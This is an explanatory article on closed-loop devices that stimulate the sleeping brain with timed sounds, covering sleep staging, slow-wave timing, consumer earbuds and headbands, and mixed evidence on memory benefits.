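# AI systems that stimulate the brain during sleep: safety, consent and regulation

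## Sleep, brain stimulation and the closed loop

In closed-loop sleep stimulation, a device records a sleeping person's brain activity and responds to it, often within a fraction of a second, with a sound, a weak electric current or some other stimulus. The technique grew largely out of laboratory research on memory, most of it recent. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* (2026), a review from Johns Hopkins University, shows fewer than 20 papers a year on stimulating the sleeping brain until about 2012 and more than 100 in 2024. Earbuds and headbands that use the technique now sell for a few hundred dollars. The devices often use machine learning to tell deep sleep from light sleep without human help, and some researchers want software to choose the stimulus as well.

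### A night of sleep

Sleep laboratories divide the night into stages using several simultaneous recordings. The main one is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or, in consumer devices, on the forehead or in the ear. Other electrodes record eye movements and muscle activity. A trained scorer then labels each 30-second stretch of the recording as wake, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3). This labelling is called sleep staging, and much of what follows depends on a machine doing it live.

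The shares in the table below come from the Johns Hopkins review. The minutes come from *Body-weight-specific and shared metabolomic responses to acute sleep loss in young adults* and are averages for 20 young adults of normal weight who slept an ordinary night in the laboratory.

| Stage | What marks it | Rough share of the night | Minutes in the measured night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Awakenings after first falling asleep | 5% | 30 |
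| N1 | Drowsiness, the passage into sleep | 10% | 12 |
| N2 | Light sleep | 40–50% | 214 |
| N3 | Slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage | 25% | 100 |
| REM | Rapid eye movements, slack muscles, most vivid dreams | 20% | 102 |

A healthy sleeper usually passes through N1, N2, N3 and REM sleep in that order, then starts again. One cycle takes about 90 minutes, though anything from 70 to 120 is normal. Drugs or illnesses such as narcolepsy can disrupt the order. *Seminar in Epileptology*, a guide to reading EEG, notes that older people have less deep sleep.

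Slow-wave sleep fills much of the early sleep cycles and shrinks in later ones, while REM sleep grows. Among the 30 normal sleepers in *Similar polysomnographic pattern in primary insomnia and major depression with objective insomnia*, REM sleep took up about 10% of the first third of the night, 21% of the second and 27% of the last. A device therefore has most of its chances to target slow waves in the first few hours, and to target dreams towards morning.

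### Slow oscillations, spindles and memory

Sleep stages last for minutes, but most stimulation devices target events that last about a second. During deep sleep, very large numbers of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fall silent together (the down-state) and then become active together (the up-state). One down-state and one up-state make up a slow oscillation. *Echoes of Pink Noise* gives a typical human rate of about 0.8 cycles per second, so a whole wave takes about 1.25 seconds. On the EEG trace, the down-state appears as a sharp dip in voltage and the up-state as the rebound after it, which lasts several hundred milliseconds. Researchers call a position within the wave the phase and measure it in degrees, like a position on a circle.

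Slow-wave sleep is a stage of sleep that researchers measure in minutes, whereas slow-wave activity is the strength of the EEG signal between 0.5 and 4 cycles per second. A stimulus can increase slow-wave activity while barely changing the time spent in slow-wave sleep.

A sleep spindle is a burst of faster waves, 11 to 16 per second, that swells and fades. Spindles arise in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and spread across the cortex. A third rhythm, the ripple, occurs at 80 to 200 cycles per second in the hippocampus, a deep structure that new memories of facts and events depend on. Electrodes on the skin cannot pick up ripples, so a wearable device has to work with slow oscillations and spindles.

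These rhythms interest engineers because of a theory about consolidation, the process by which a new, fragile memory becomes stable. According to the leading account, active systems consolidation, the brain first stores a memory in the hippocampus and the cortex in parallel. During slow-wave sleep, the hippocampus then replays the memory repeatedly, and each replay strengthens the version in the cortex. *Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling* (Ng, Noh and Spencer, 2025) breaks the proposed timing into steps. Slow oscillations drive the ripples during which replay happens, the ripples fall in the troughs of spindles, and the spindles peak during the up-state. Cortical neurons are most excitable in the up-state, so the replayed memory would arrive when the cortex is most ready to change.

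Ng and her colleagues pooled 23 studies and found that people remembered more when their fast spindles, measured over the front of the head, lined up precisely and strongly with their slow oscillations. This is a correlation, and the studies were small, with about 32 participants on average. *Human brain-wide activation of sleep rhythms* (Wang, Zou and Liu, 2026) combined EEG with brain scans in 107 sleeping people. It found that spindles peaked just before the up-state, and that this pairing went with higher activity in the thalamus and the hippocampus. The theory predicts this, but the activity is only indirect evidence that a memory is being transferred.

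Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* that replay also happens during quiet wakefulness. They add that the hippocampus can stay involved in old memories, so the idea that memories transfer from one store to another is too simple. The role of REM sleep is less clear, although some evidence ties it to emotional memories. Still, if the timing of sleep rhythms helps determine what people remember, well-timed stimulation of those rhythms might change what they remember.

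### Open and closed loops

The simplest way to stimulate a sleeper's brain is with an open loop, in which somebody fixes the settings in advance and doesn't adjust them in response to measurements. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep Modulation*, give the example of pink noise, a soft hiss like steady rain, played at one volume all night.

A closed loop feeds measurements back into the stimulation. The idea comes from control engineering, where the textbook form is

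u(t) = K[r(t) − y(t)].

Here y(t) is what the sensor measures at time t, r(t) is the desired value, and K is the rule that turns the gap between them into an action, u(t). In a thermostat, r is the temperature on the dial, y is the temperature of the room and u is the heat. Sleep devices fit this formula loosely, because nobody specifies the ideal brain voltage for each moment of the night. A typical rule is closer to "if the sleeper is in N3 and a down-state has just begun, play a sound in the up-state that follows". The feedback comes from the brain's activity over the next few seconds, which determines whether another sound plays.

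Liu and colleagues call a system "closed loop" only if it keeps adjusting its strategy in light of the results, which would exclude many such devices. They class a machine that detects deep sleep and then runs a fixed programme as a "state-dependent" open loop. The Johns Hopkins review and the manufacturers use the term more broadly, for any device that measures the brain or body, decides from that measurement whether and how to stimulate, and measures again. The broad sense is more useful for questions of safety and consent, because even the simplest of these devices acts on a sleeping person based on a reading that nobody checks at the time. Most of the research does not use closed loops. In a review of 148 studies of sleep and stimulation cited by Liu and colleagues, only 20 did.

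One turn of the loop, for a device that plays sounds, goes as follows.

1. The sensor picks up very small voltages, typically about 10 to 100 millionths of a volt. An amplifier enlarges them and filters remove interference. This is ordinary signal processing.
2. A classifier sorts the incoming signal into sleep stages. Machine learning usually enters here: developers train the program on nights that people have already scored, until its labels agree well enough with theirs.
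3. A timing rule picks the moment. The common version looks for the dip of a down-state and waits 300 to 500 milliseconds, so that the stimulus lands in the up-state. Other versions estimate the phase continuously. Either can run on conventional signal processing with no machine learning at all.
4. The stimulus goes out, for example a burst of pink noise lasting 50 milliseconds.
5. The sensor, which has been recording throughout, now picks up the brain's response. If it shows an arousal, meaning a brief shift towards waking that the sleeper may never remember, the device can hold back. Otherwise it looks for the next wave.

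A closed-loop sleep stimulation system can be built with ordinary equipment. *Acoustic Stimulation to Improve Sleep* (Gurumurthi, Abdalla and Ludeke, 2026) describes a complete one built as a student engineering project. The system uses machine learning and signal processing to identify slow-wave sleep from a single EEG channel, then times pink noise to the predicted peaks of the slow waves.

A device can repeat these five steps for months with the same settings. Some systems add a sixth step, in which the software changes its own settings based on the results. In the modest form, it adjusts the delay to the length of a person's slow waves, and the Johns Hopkins review calls such adaptations increasingly standard. Liu and colleagues propose a more ambitious framework based on reinforcement learning, in which software tries different stimuli, scores the sleep that follows using a measure that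 someone has to choose, and shifts towards the stimuli that scored well.

### Kinds of stimulation

Sound is the easiest stimulus to use in a closed loop, because electric current disturbs the EEG, sometimes for several seconds, and the device cannot read brain activity during that time. Short noises timed to slow oscillations are meant to deepen sleep and improve memory. Targeted memory reactivation repeats a sound or smell from a daytime lesson during sleep, in the hope of strengthening the memory of that lesson. Targeted dream incubation uses prompts around the time of falling asleep to bring a chosen theme into dreams, while cues given during REM sleep are meant to help people realise that they are dreaming. Weak currents through the scalp act more directly on slow oscillations and spindles, and ultrasound can reach deeper into the brain. *Get Better Sleep With Ultrasound Patch That Boosts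 REM Rest* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes a patch from the University of Texas at Austin that combines ultrasound with EEG electrodes. Its developers tried it on 28 people to bring on and lengthen REM sleep, and hope to use it to treat post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and insomnia. Neurofeedback instead plays or shows people a signal made from their own brain activity so that they learn to change that activity.

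### Products on sale in 2026

Philips advertised a consumer headband for spring 2018, with two small sensors that detected slow-wave sleep and tones that were supposed to enhance it. In 2026, the range of products is wider and they cover more of the night. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes devices that read brain and muscle signals as now shipping at commercial scale. It singles out two sleep products that try to change the brain's state as well as observe it.

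Smartbuds are wireless earbuds that NextSense launched in February 2026. Most sleep trackers infer sleep stages from heart rate and movement, but according to the audio site SoundGuys, these earbuds have six EEG sensors. The trade magazine TWICE gave a launch price of $399.99, with an introductory offer of $249. By August, *I Tested Brain-Adaptive Earbuds to See If They Could Improve My Sleep* (Plante, 2026) listed them at $299. Their main feature is Slow Wave Boost. According to Shure's *What is slow wave boost?*, a help page by NextSense's head of product, the earbuds detect deep sleep and play a soft burst of pink noise at the right moment, "without you ever noticing it's happening". The earbuds also use these sensors to pause an audiobook once the listener falls asleep.

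The other is the Muse S Athena, a fabric headband from the Toronto company InteraXon, which cost $539 with a year's subscription in the company's early Black Friday sale in 2026. At bedtime, it plays stories and soundscapes that respond to the wearer's brainwaves and switch off when the wearer falls asleep. In deep sleep, a feature named Deep Sleep Boost, which the company describes as closed-loop, times pulses of pink noise to the slow waves and pauses them if it detects signs of disturbed sleep. Users turn the feature on in an app, which lets them set its intensity and timing and later shows them when it was active. Subscribers can also have the headband wake them in the middle of a dream, so that they remember it, or during light sleep near morning. The company says these features rely on a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, which it trained on more than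 a billion minutes of EEG from users' sessions. It sells the headband as a "general wellness product", a US regulatory category for low-risk products that make no medical claims.

These devices and the experiments behind them raise three questions. The first is whether they work, and whether that means larger brain waves, longer sleep, better memory or an easier morning. The second is what harm they can do, in a single night or over long-term use. The third is who agreed to the stimulation, since the person receiving it is asleep and may have consented only by tapping a phone before bed.

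## How a device reads sleep and times a stimulus

Before each sound, a device has to judge both the sleep stage and the phase of the current slow oscillation. The software can use half a minute or more of EEG to judge the stage, but the phase changes within tens of milliseconds. If the software misjudges the stage, the device plays sounds during light sleep, REM sleep or wakefulness, and if it misjudges the phase, the sounds come at the wrong point in the wave even when the stage is right.

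### Cleaning the signal

Electrodes pick up mains hum, muscle activity and eye movements along with brain waves. A filter can remove hum and muscle activity because they are mostly faster than slow oscillations. A simple detector keeps the band from 0.25 to 4 cycles per second, according to *Closed-loop auditory stimulation of sleep slow oscillations*, a review of methods by Jafarzadeh Esfahani, Farboud and colleagues (2023).

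Filtering makes it harder to time a stimulus accurately. On a stored recording, researchers can run the filter forwards and then backwards so that the two delays cancel. A live device can't do this because it doesn't yet have the signal that comes next, so its filter either delays the wave or distorts the most recent stretch, which the timing depends on.

Some artefacts are as slow as the brain's slow waves, so a frequency filter cannot separate them. Sweat makes the voltage drift, and a rolling eye produces a large, slow swing. Jongejan, van der Heijden and Talamini (2026), in *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation of Slow Oscillations Using a Wireless EEG Headband*, recorded 26 young adults with a forehead headband and full laboratory equipment at the same time. The headband's signal was about 40% smaller and contained more of both artefacts. They had to drop five people because of the headband's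 signal, although their laboratory recordings were good enough to keep.

When a signal is noisy, a sleep laboratory can switch to a cleaner channel, and a human scorer can ignore the bad stretch. A headband has only a few channels, usually with dry electrodes that make poorer contact, and automatic staging programs don't usually check for artefacts. In *eegFloss*, Sikder, Zerr and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to detect them, using 127 hand-labelled nights. The model correctly kept about 94% of the usable signal. However, their software cleans finished recordings, while a stimulation device has to detect artefacts before it plays the next sound.

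### Staging sleep as it happens

A live device must classify sleep using only past data, whereas a human scorer can also look at what came next. The device in *Boosting Recovery During Sleep by Means of Auditory Stimulation* separates non-REM sleep from everything else by comparing slow (delta) and fast (beta) waves over the previous 80 seconds. *An end-to-end framework for real-time automatic sleep stage classification* describes a program that scores the latest 30 seconds of data every second. A longer window gives steadier labels but reacts later. Ten seconds after someone wakes up, two-thirds of a 30-second window is still sleep, as is seven-eighths of an 80-second window.

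Designers add checks that respond faster than sleep-stage labels. The home device used in *Auditory deep sleep stimulation in older adults at home* plays a sound only when four conditions hold at once: the person is in non-REM sleep, slow waves are strong, beta waves are weak, and the current wave has reached the target phase. A rise in beta activity can reveal an arousal well before the stage label changes.

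The staging program can be very small. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An In-Ear Sleep Modulation SoC Featuring a CNN-LSTM Accelerator*, built an earpiece chip that stages sleep with a neural network and times bursts of pink noise, using less than a thousandth of a watt in total. It detected 98.3% of true deep sleep (its sensitivity) and correctly classified 93.0% of everything else as not deep sleep (its specificity). Both figures come from a public set of laboratory recordings, not from recordings made in the ear, and the team chose a setting that favours finding deep sleep over getting all five stages right.

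Those percentages make a device seem more precise than it is, because most of the night isn't deep sleep. Suppose 20% of a night's 960 half-minute epochs (eight hours) are deep sleep, and a device with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 stimulates in every epoch it labels as deep sleep. It correctly labels 163 of the 192 deep-sleep epochs (192 × 0.85) and mislabels 38 of the other 768 (768 × 0.05). So 38 of the 201 stimulated epochs, about one in five, fall outside deep sleep. The table repeats the calculation for a person with half as much deep sleep, and for a device with the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' chip.

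| | Illustration | Same device, 10% deep sleep | Chip's accuracy, 20% deep sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sleep epochs in the night | 192 | 96 | 192 |
| Stimulated correctly | 163 | 82 | 189 |
| Stimulated outside deep sleep | 38 | 43 | 54 |
| Share of stimulation outside deep sleep | 19% | 35% | 22% |

The chip misses almost no deep sleep, but it misplaces slightly more of its stimulation than the imaginary device. The middle column is realistic for poor sleepers. *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* (Frati Savietto, Guillot and colleagues, 2026) reports on 38 people with symptoms of insomnia, who averaged 960 epochs a night, of which only 10.1% were deep sleep. People with little deep sleep have the most to gain from such a device, but they would also have the largest share of their sounds misplaced.

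The calculations are a worst case in one respect, because most devices also wait for a large slow wave and so would not stimulate during some of the mislabelled epochs. Many experiments also stimulate in N2 on purpose, so doing so by mistake matters less than stimulating during REM sleep or wakefulness.

### Wearable staging against laboratory scoring

Markov, Elgendi and Menon (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices*, reviewed 43 studies that checked wearable EEG against a reference, nearly always laboratory scoring. In studies that used all five stages, the wearable and the reference agreed on 78% of epochs on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.68. Deep sleep was the easiest stage to recognise, with a sensitivity of 0.79, and N1 was by far the hardest, at 0.36. For comparison, Markov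 and colleagues cite an average agreement of 82.6% between human scorers.

Most of these studies tested only healthy people, and most took place in laboratories. Participants put the device on themselves in only one study. The table lists five studies from the review that used automatic scoring, including four of older people or people with sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The last column matters most for stimulation because it gives the share of epochs labelled as deep sleep that were actually deep sleep.

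| People tested | Device | Number | Kappa | Deep sleep found | "Deep sleep" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly healthy, average age 35 | Dreem headband | 25 | 0.73 | 87% | 76% |
| Older adults, some with Alzheimer's disease | Dreem headband | 62 | 0.58 | 65% | 83% |
| Mostly healthy, aged 65 to 83 | In-ear prototype | 13 | 0.64 | 74% | 79% |
| Suspected sleep apnoea | Forehead patch | 106 | 0.70 | 76% | 57% |
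| Mostly sleep apnoea (four stages) | Umind-Sleep | 197 | 0.73 | 79% | 79% |

The Dreem headband missed about a third of deep sleep in the older group, compared with an eighth in the younger group. With the forehead patch, 43% of the epochs labelled as deep sleep were not deep sleep, which is much worse than in the illustration above. In another study of ten people with Parkinson's disease, the Dreem software detected 87% of deep sleep but only 54% of wakefulness. Qin and Chee (2025) report in *Convenient characterization of sleep EEG in persons at risk* that only about 75% of the recordings in the older Dreem group were good enough for measuring slow waves and spindles, even with technicians supervising.

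Other results are more encouraging. *Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor* tested the Muse-S headband on 56 adults and got usable data from 47. Kappa was 0.76, with similar results in the small subgroup who had breathing disorders, though the headband overestimated deep sleep by 15 minutes a night. In the insomnia study, the Waveband headband agreed with the consensus of human scorers on 87.3% of epochs, about the same as the individual scorers did (85.9%). It measured total sleep time more reliably than minutes of deep sleep. Several of the study's authors work for the company that makes the headband. Its software stages the night on a remote server after the person has got up, which is too late for a device that has to act during the night.

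Training on large EEG collections mainly helps a program handle varied recordings. *AnySleep* (Grieger, Raskob and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network built from 20,589 nights of recordings in 28 datasets. Earlier programs often needed a fixed set of electrodes, but this one uses whatever channels are available. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common sleep stages equal weight, it scored 0.77 with seven channels and 0.71 with a single channel at the back of the head. This flexibility is useful for wearables, which differ in where they place their electrodes. But the researchers used complete recordings from clinics and laboratories, so the scores don't show how well the network would work live on a noisy headband.

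### Finding the wave and predicting its phase

Once the software has found deep sleep, it has to detect individual waves. The common method, which takes very little computing, is to deliver the stimulus a fixed delay after the dip of a down-state. A dip counts only if the voltage drops past a threshold, often −75 millionths of a volt (µV). *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance* used a threshold of −80 µV and a delay of half a second, then paused detection for three seconds.

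A fixed threshold can miss small waves. A wave that dips to −75 µV in the laboratory would reach only about −45 µV on a headband with 40% less amplitude, so the detector would miss it. Older people's slow waves already tend to be small. The fixed delay can also cause errors, because it is set for a particular wave frequency. If the wave is roughly symmetrical, it takes half a cycle to go from the bottom of the down-state to the top of the up-state. At one cycle per second that is 500 milliseconds, so a half-second delay puts the stimulus on the peak. At 0.8 cycles per second the same delay puts it 36 degrees early, and at 0.6 it is 72 degrees early.

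A phase-locked loop, a technique from radio engineering, tracks brain waves as their length changes. The software runs an artificial wave alongside the EEG, keeps adjusting its speed until the two stay in step, and reads the phase from the artificial one. In *Acoustic Enhancement of Sleep Slow Oscillations and Concomitant Memory Improvement*, a study of older adults, the artificial wave started at 0.85 cycles per second, and only after slow waves had been strong for at least 75 seconds and six of them had dipped past −40 µV within half a minute. The method suits long, regular runs of waves, because an isolated wave, or one that suddenly changes pace, ends before the loop catches up. According to *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep*, engineers who tested a phase-locked loop and a simple fixed-step rule on recorded human EEG found the fixed-step rule more reliable.

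Sine fitting starts again with every wave. Jongejan and colleagues' software repeatedly fits a sine curve to the latest 1.6 seconds of unfiltered signal and extends the curve into the future. It plays a sound only if the fit is close enough and the target phase is 24 to 34 milliseconds away, which leaves time for the equipment to respond. The method doesn't need waves of a particular size. Its weakness is the sine curve itself: a real slow oscillation has a sharp dip and a longer rebound, and 1.6 seconds covers little more than one cycle. In the headband test, the sounds came 26 degrees early on average. (Talamini, one of the authors, is an inventor of the patented method.)

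The position of the headband's electrodes turns its trace upside down compared with a standard laboratory recording. Jongejan and colleagues allowed for this in the same test, but software that didn't would get the phase wrong by half a cycle.

Newer predictors learn from recordings. *A Bayesian Optimized Biquad Filter-Burg Model for Real-Time EEG Phase Estimation* (2026) describes several. One learns to reproduce from live EEG the phase that a forwards-and-backwards filter would have found afterwards. Another is a neural network that estimates phase directly from raw EEG. Its developers ran it live in a freely moving rat and tried it on human alpha waves, a faster rhythm typical of relaxed wakefulness. Tuning a predictor to each person also improves it substantially. Researchers don't yet know how well the deep-learning versions handle short-lived rhythms triggered by a stimulus. This is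 a serious gap for sleep devices because every sound they play can trigger a new slow wave.

The Johns Hopkins review found no study that compared fixed delays with phase tracking in sleeping people and measured the effects on both brain and behaviour, so it is too early to say which method is better.

### How large the timing errors are

A delay shifts the stimulus relative to the brain wave by 360 × frequency × delay degrees, with frequency in cycles per second and delay in seconds. For a typical slow oscillation of 0.8 cycles per second, a 100-millisecond delay shifts the sound by about 29 degrees. The Johns Hopkins review puts the total delay of research systems at under 100 to 150 milliseconds, which is a shift of at most about 43 degrees. Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues warn that delays in the amplifier, computer and loudspeaker can add up to several hundred milliseconds. Delays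 are often manageable for slow oscillations, but a spindle at 13 cycles per second completes a cycle in 77 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond delay would miss the intended cycle.

The software can correct for a constant delay by triggering the sound earlier, but it can't correct for a delay that changes from one sound to the next. Delays vary more over wireless links than over cables.

To measure the scatter that remains, researchers treat each sound as an arrow of length 1 that points to its phase on a circle. R is the length of the average arrow. It equals 1 if every sound lands at the same phase, and it is close to 0 if they land all around the circle. A University of Oxford poster from 2026, *Investigating the Effects of Closed-Loop Auditory Stimulation During Sleep in Older Adults*, gives preliminary figures for 10,391 sounds over 12 nights. On average they arrived 40 degrees before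 the peak of the up-state, and R was 0.81. The circular standard deviation is

√(−2 ln R) = √(−2 ln 0.81) ≈ 0.65 radians ≈ 37 degrees,

or about 130 milliseconds at 0.8 cycles per second. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the sounds landed within 130 milliseconds of the average. Roughly one in eleven would have come too early for the up-state, counting that as the half of the cycle centred on the peak. The number of sounds per night varied enormously (866 on average, with a standard deviation of 718), so a few nights may dominate the pooled figure.

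Jongejan and colleagues' headband did less well. R was 0.54 when they measured phase on the headband's own signal, which the same formula converts to 64 degrees, or about 220 milliseconds. On the laboratory EEG from the same nights, R was 0.38, which converts to 80 degrees. (They report 55 and 64 degrees because they define the standard deviation differently.) The gap is a reason for caution about any device that checks its timing only against its own recording, because if noise distorts the signal, it distorts the timing and the check in the same way. Even good laboratory figures are approximate, because measuring phase requires heavy filtering and the sound starts to change the wave almost at once.

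The timing precision a device needs depends on the sleeper. In young adults, a sound can be off by a few tens of degrees and still land on the rising part of the wave, where it strengthens slow oscillations. The useful window shrinks with age, so a device needs more precise timing for older people, whose slow waves are also smaller. Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues cite experiments in which sounds at the start of the down-going wave delayed or ended the run of slow waves. But Jongejan and colleagues aimed at the same point and still recorded stronger slow waves, so the best target isn't fully settled. It is also unknown whether tighter timing would improve results such as memory.

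### Pausing after an arousal

A device should stop playing sounds when the sleeper has an arousal, whether it was caused by a sound that was too loud or badly timed or happened by itself. In *Deep sleep maintains learning efficiency of the human brain*, the system played nothing when tension in the chin muscles rose above a set level. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During REM Sleep in Patients With Social Anxiety Disorder*, a Dreem headband played sounds during REM sleep and paused for 90 seconds after a movement, 45 after an alpha wave, 10 after a blink and 4 after a bad signal. The Johns Hopkins review also recommends 10 to 20 seconds of quiet after every three to five slow waves, even when nothing has gone wrong.

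All of this depends on detecting arousals, which is harder than staging sleep. Arousals last only seconds, so a 30-second label usually misses them. When Grieger and colleagues' network labelled sleep in 30-second stretches, it marked only 7.7% of the arousal time identified by experts as wake. With labels about every two seconds, it marked 57.7%. Even at its best, the network found only about half of the individual arousals, and about half of its detections were false alarms.

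In the headband test, Jongejan and colleagues found that people were no more likely to move into lighter sleep after blocks of sound than after silent ones. This offers limited reassurance because they compared sleep stages, which miss most short arousals. Experimenters also watched the recordings all night and paused the sounds by hand. Jongejan and colleagues say that independent use would require automatic staging to replace this monitoring.

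A pause can only prevent the next sound, so the volume also matters. The right volume differs between people, partly because hearing declines with age. Jafarzadeh Esfahani and colleagues advise starting quietly on a trial night and raising the volume until the EEG shows a response without an arousal. They consider trial nights impractical at home, where the device has to adapt to a new user without anyone watching.

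## Sounds timed to slow brain waves

A short sound played in the up-state of a slow oscillation makes the next one or two waves larger. Many laboratories have reproduced this result, and *The Future of Non‐Invasive Brain Stimulation in Sleep Medicine*, a review from 2025, rates the method as highly reliable at changing slow waves. It is much less clear whether the larger waves benefit the sleeper. The first experiment found a large improvement in memory, but later ones have often found a smaller improvement or none, and studies that measured sleep itself have found little change.

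### How a click enlarges the next waves

The usual 50-millisecond burst of pink noise sounds like a soft click. A sleeping brain often responds to a click with a single large slow wave, called a K-complex. *Auditory Closed-Loop Stimulation of the Sleep Slow Oscillation Enhances Memory* (Ngo, Martinetz and colleagues, 2013) reports that this wave has a down-state about 500 milliseconds after the sound, then a broader up-state that peaks at about 900 milliseconds.

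A natural slow oscillation has nearly the same rhythm. If a click comes at the peak of an up-state, the brain is due to enter its next down-state about half a second later, just when the click produces one. The two add together, so more neurons fall silent at once and more become active together afterwards. *Sounding It Out* (Harrington and Cairney, 2021) proposes this explanation but calls it speculative.

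The sounds also produce extra spindles. According to *Auditory stimulation during sleep suppresses spike activity in benign epilepsy*, the down-state that follows a sound strongly inhibits cells in the thalamus, which then rebound with bursts of firing at spindle frequency. The spindle therefore appears in the next up-state, when it helps memory most according to the consolidation theory.

Repeating the clicks has a limited effect. In a follow-up experiment that Harrington and Cairney describe, Ngo's group compared two clicks with up to four in a row, and the longer series worked no better for slow waves, spindles or memory. In studies with five clicks, the waves usually shrank after the third. The brain may have a mechanism that stops the rhythm from building up, possibly to protect against seizures, in which very large numbers of neurons also fire in step. *Protocol for modulating anesthesia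 delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation* (2026) adds that the clicks have no lasting effect beyond the waves they act on directly.

The clicks regroup slow waves more than they add new ones. During the hours of stimulation, Ngo and colleagues counted about 780 slow oscillations in deep sleep with sounds and about 800 without. EEG power rose by about 9% between 0.5 and 1 cycle per second but fell by about 5% between 1 and 4 cycles per second, and overall slow-wave activity did not change. These figures support the claim that the clicks make slow waves larger, but not that they increase deep sleep.

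### The 2013 experiment

Ngo and colleagues tested 11 healthy volunteers, eight women and three men, with an average age of 24. Each slept in the laboratory for two experimental nights at least a week apart, one with sounds and one with the same equipment but no sounds (the sham condition). In the evening, they studied 120 pairs of loosely related words, such as "brain" and "consciousness". They then took a test in which they saw the first word of each pair and had to name the second. The screen showed the right answer after each response, so most people did better the next morning than the evening before.

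The sounds began about five minutes into stable sleep and continued for three and a half hours. The system used the delay method described earlier, with the delay adjusted to each person's slow waves. A second click came 1.075 seconds after the first, and then the system paused for 2.5 seconds.

After the night with sounds, people remembered 22.2 more words than they had the evening before, compared with 13.0 more after the silent night. Spindles in the up-state were also larger with the sounds. People with larger spindles gained more words, but this was also true on the silent night.

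To test whether timing mattered, the team gave seven other people badly timed clicks. A pilot with four people had shown that moving both clicks half a second earlier did not disturb the waves enough, because the first click delayed the next wave and the second then landed in its up-state. The team therefore moved the clicks earlier and also halved the gap between them. This broke up the runs of slow waves, and memory was no better than after silence. The result fits the theory, but seven people are too few to show that timing made the difference.

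### Larger waves without better memory

Six years later, Henin and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment in New York. *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance* reports two studies. In the first, 12 young adults learned 100 unrelated word pairs and the layout of a virtual city before an afternoon nap. The clicks enlarged their slow waves and spindles but did not improve their memory of the word pairs or the city.

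The second study followed the 2013 method as closely as possible, with 19 people and an English translation of the same German word pairs. The main change was that the person running the memory tests did not know which night had included sounds. The clicks again produced runs of slow waves with larger spindles. Recall improved by 23.9 words after the night with sounds and by 25.0 after the silent night. In a Bayesian analysis, the memory results were about four times as likely if the sounds had no effect as if they had one.

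| Words gained overnight | With sounds | Silent night |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 experiment (11 people) | 22.2 | 13.0 |
| 2019 repetition (19 people) | 23.9 | 25.0 |

The two groups gained about the same number of words with sounds, so the disagreement comes from the silent nights. The volunteers in 2013 may have done unusually badly without sounds, or those in New York may have had less to gain from stimulation. The New York group recalled only about half the pairs in the morning, so they still had room to improve. Their natural slow waves were also slower, at 0.87 cycles per second instead of 1.03, so the second click came about 75 milliseconds early. This 23-degree error is small compared with those of the wearable devices described earlier.

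Another possibility is that the clicks have mixed effects on ripples, which these experiments could not record. In *Single closed‐loop acoustic stimulation targeting memory consolidation...*, Aksamaz, Mölle and colleagues tested this in mice that had to remember where objects were. During the three hours between learning and test, the mice heard clicks at one of four phases of the slow oscillation, or no clicks. At every phase, a click caused a brief jump in ripples, then suppressed them for about a second and suppressed spindles for longer. Memory was not significantly better than without sound, although mice did better with clicks in the up-state than with clicks at one of the other phases. If the same happens in people, a click might trigger one round of memory replay but suppress the next.

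One human experiment is consistent with this. Harrington and Cairney describe an open-loop study that played clicks in groups of three. Spindles grew just after the first click, but spindle power fell over the whole stimulation period, and memory did not improve.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools many studies. To compare results from different tests, it converts each one into an effect size, which is the difference between the two conditions divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of people's scores. In the 2013 experiment, the sounds added 9.2 words and the standard deviation on the night without sounds was about 8.3 words, so the effect size was about 1.1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

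*The impact of acoustic stimulation during sleep on memory and sleep architecture* (Stanyer, Baniqued and colleagues, 2022) pooled 16 studies and found an effect size of 0.68 in adults under 35, rising to 0.87 for declarative memory (memory for facts and events). It found no significant benefit in older people. *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep* (Harlow, Jané and colleagues, 2023) covered only memory for word pairs, in 12 studies with 206 people, and found a much smaller effect. It also rechecked a 2021 meta-analysis by Wunderlin and colleagues.

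| Meta-analysis | Results pooled | Effect on memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunderlin and colleagues | All | 0.25 | −0.02 to 0.53 |
| Wunderlin and colleagues | Timed sounds, no elderly people | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| Stanyer and colleagues | Adults under 35 | 0.68 | 0.06 to 1.30 |
| Harlow and colleagues | All | 0.14 | −0.14 to 0.42 |
| Harlow and colleagues | Timed sounds, no elderly people | 0.23 | −0.12 to 0.58 |

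Harlow and colleagues reproduced Wunderlin's figures almost exactly. But when they added three results from two newer papers, one on children and one that used unrelated word pairs, the benefit of timed sounds in younger people was no longer significant.

Harlow and colleagues could not reproduce Stanyer's figures. For the 2013 experiment, Stanyer and colleagues had used an effect size of 3.68, while Harlow and colleagues calculated 1.07. For the follow-up by Ngo's group, the figures were 2.66 and 0.65. Harlow and colleagues do not explain the gap, but mistaking standard errors for standard deviations could. The 2013 paper prints standard errors, which are much smaller. Dividing 9.2 words by the average standard error of about 2.4 gives 3.8, or 3.7 after the usual correction for small samples, which is close to Stanyer's 3.68. Whatever the cause, the estimate of 0.68 is probably too high.

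The sounds strengthened slow oscillations in every study in Harlow's analysis that measured them, with effect sizes from 0.48 to 2.91. But the studies with the largest increases in slow waves did not have the largest gains in memory.
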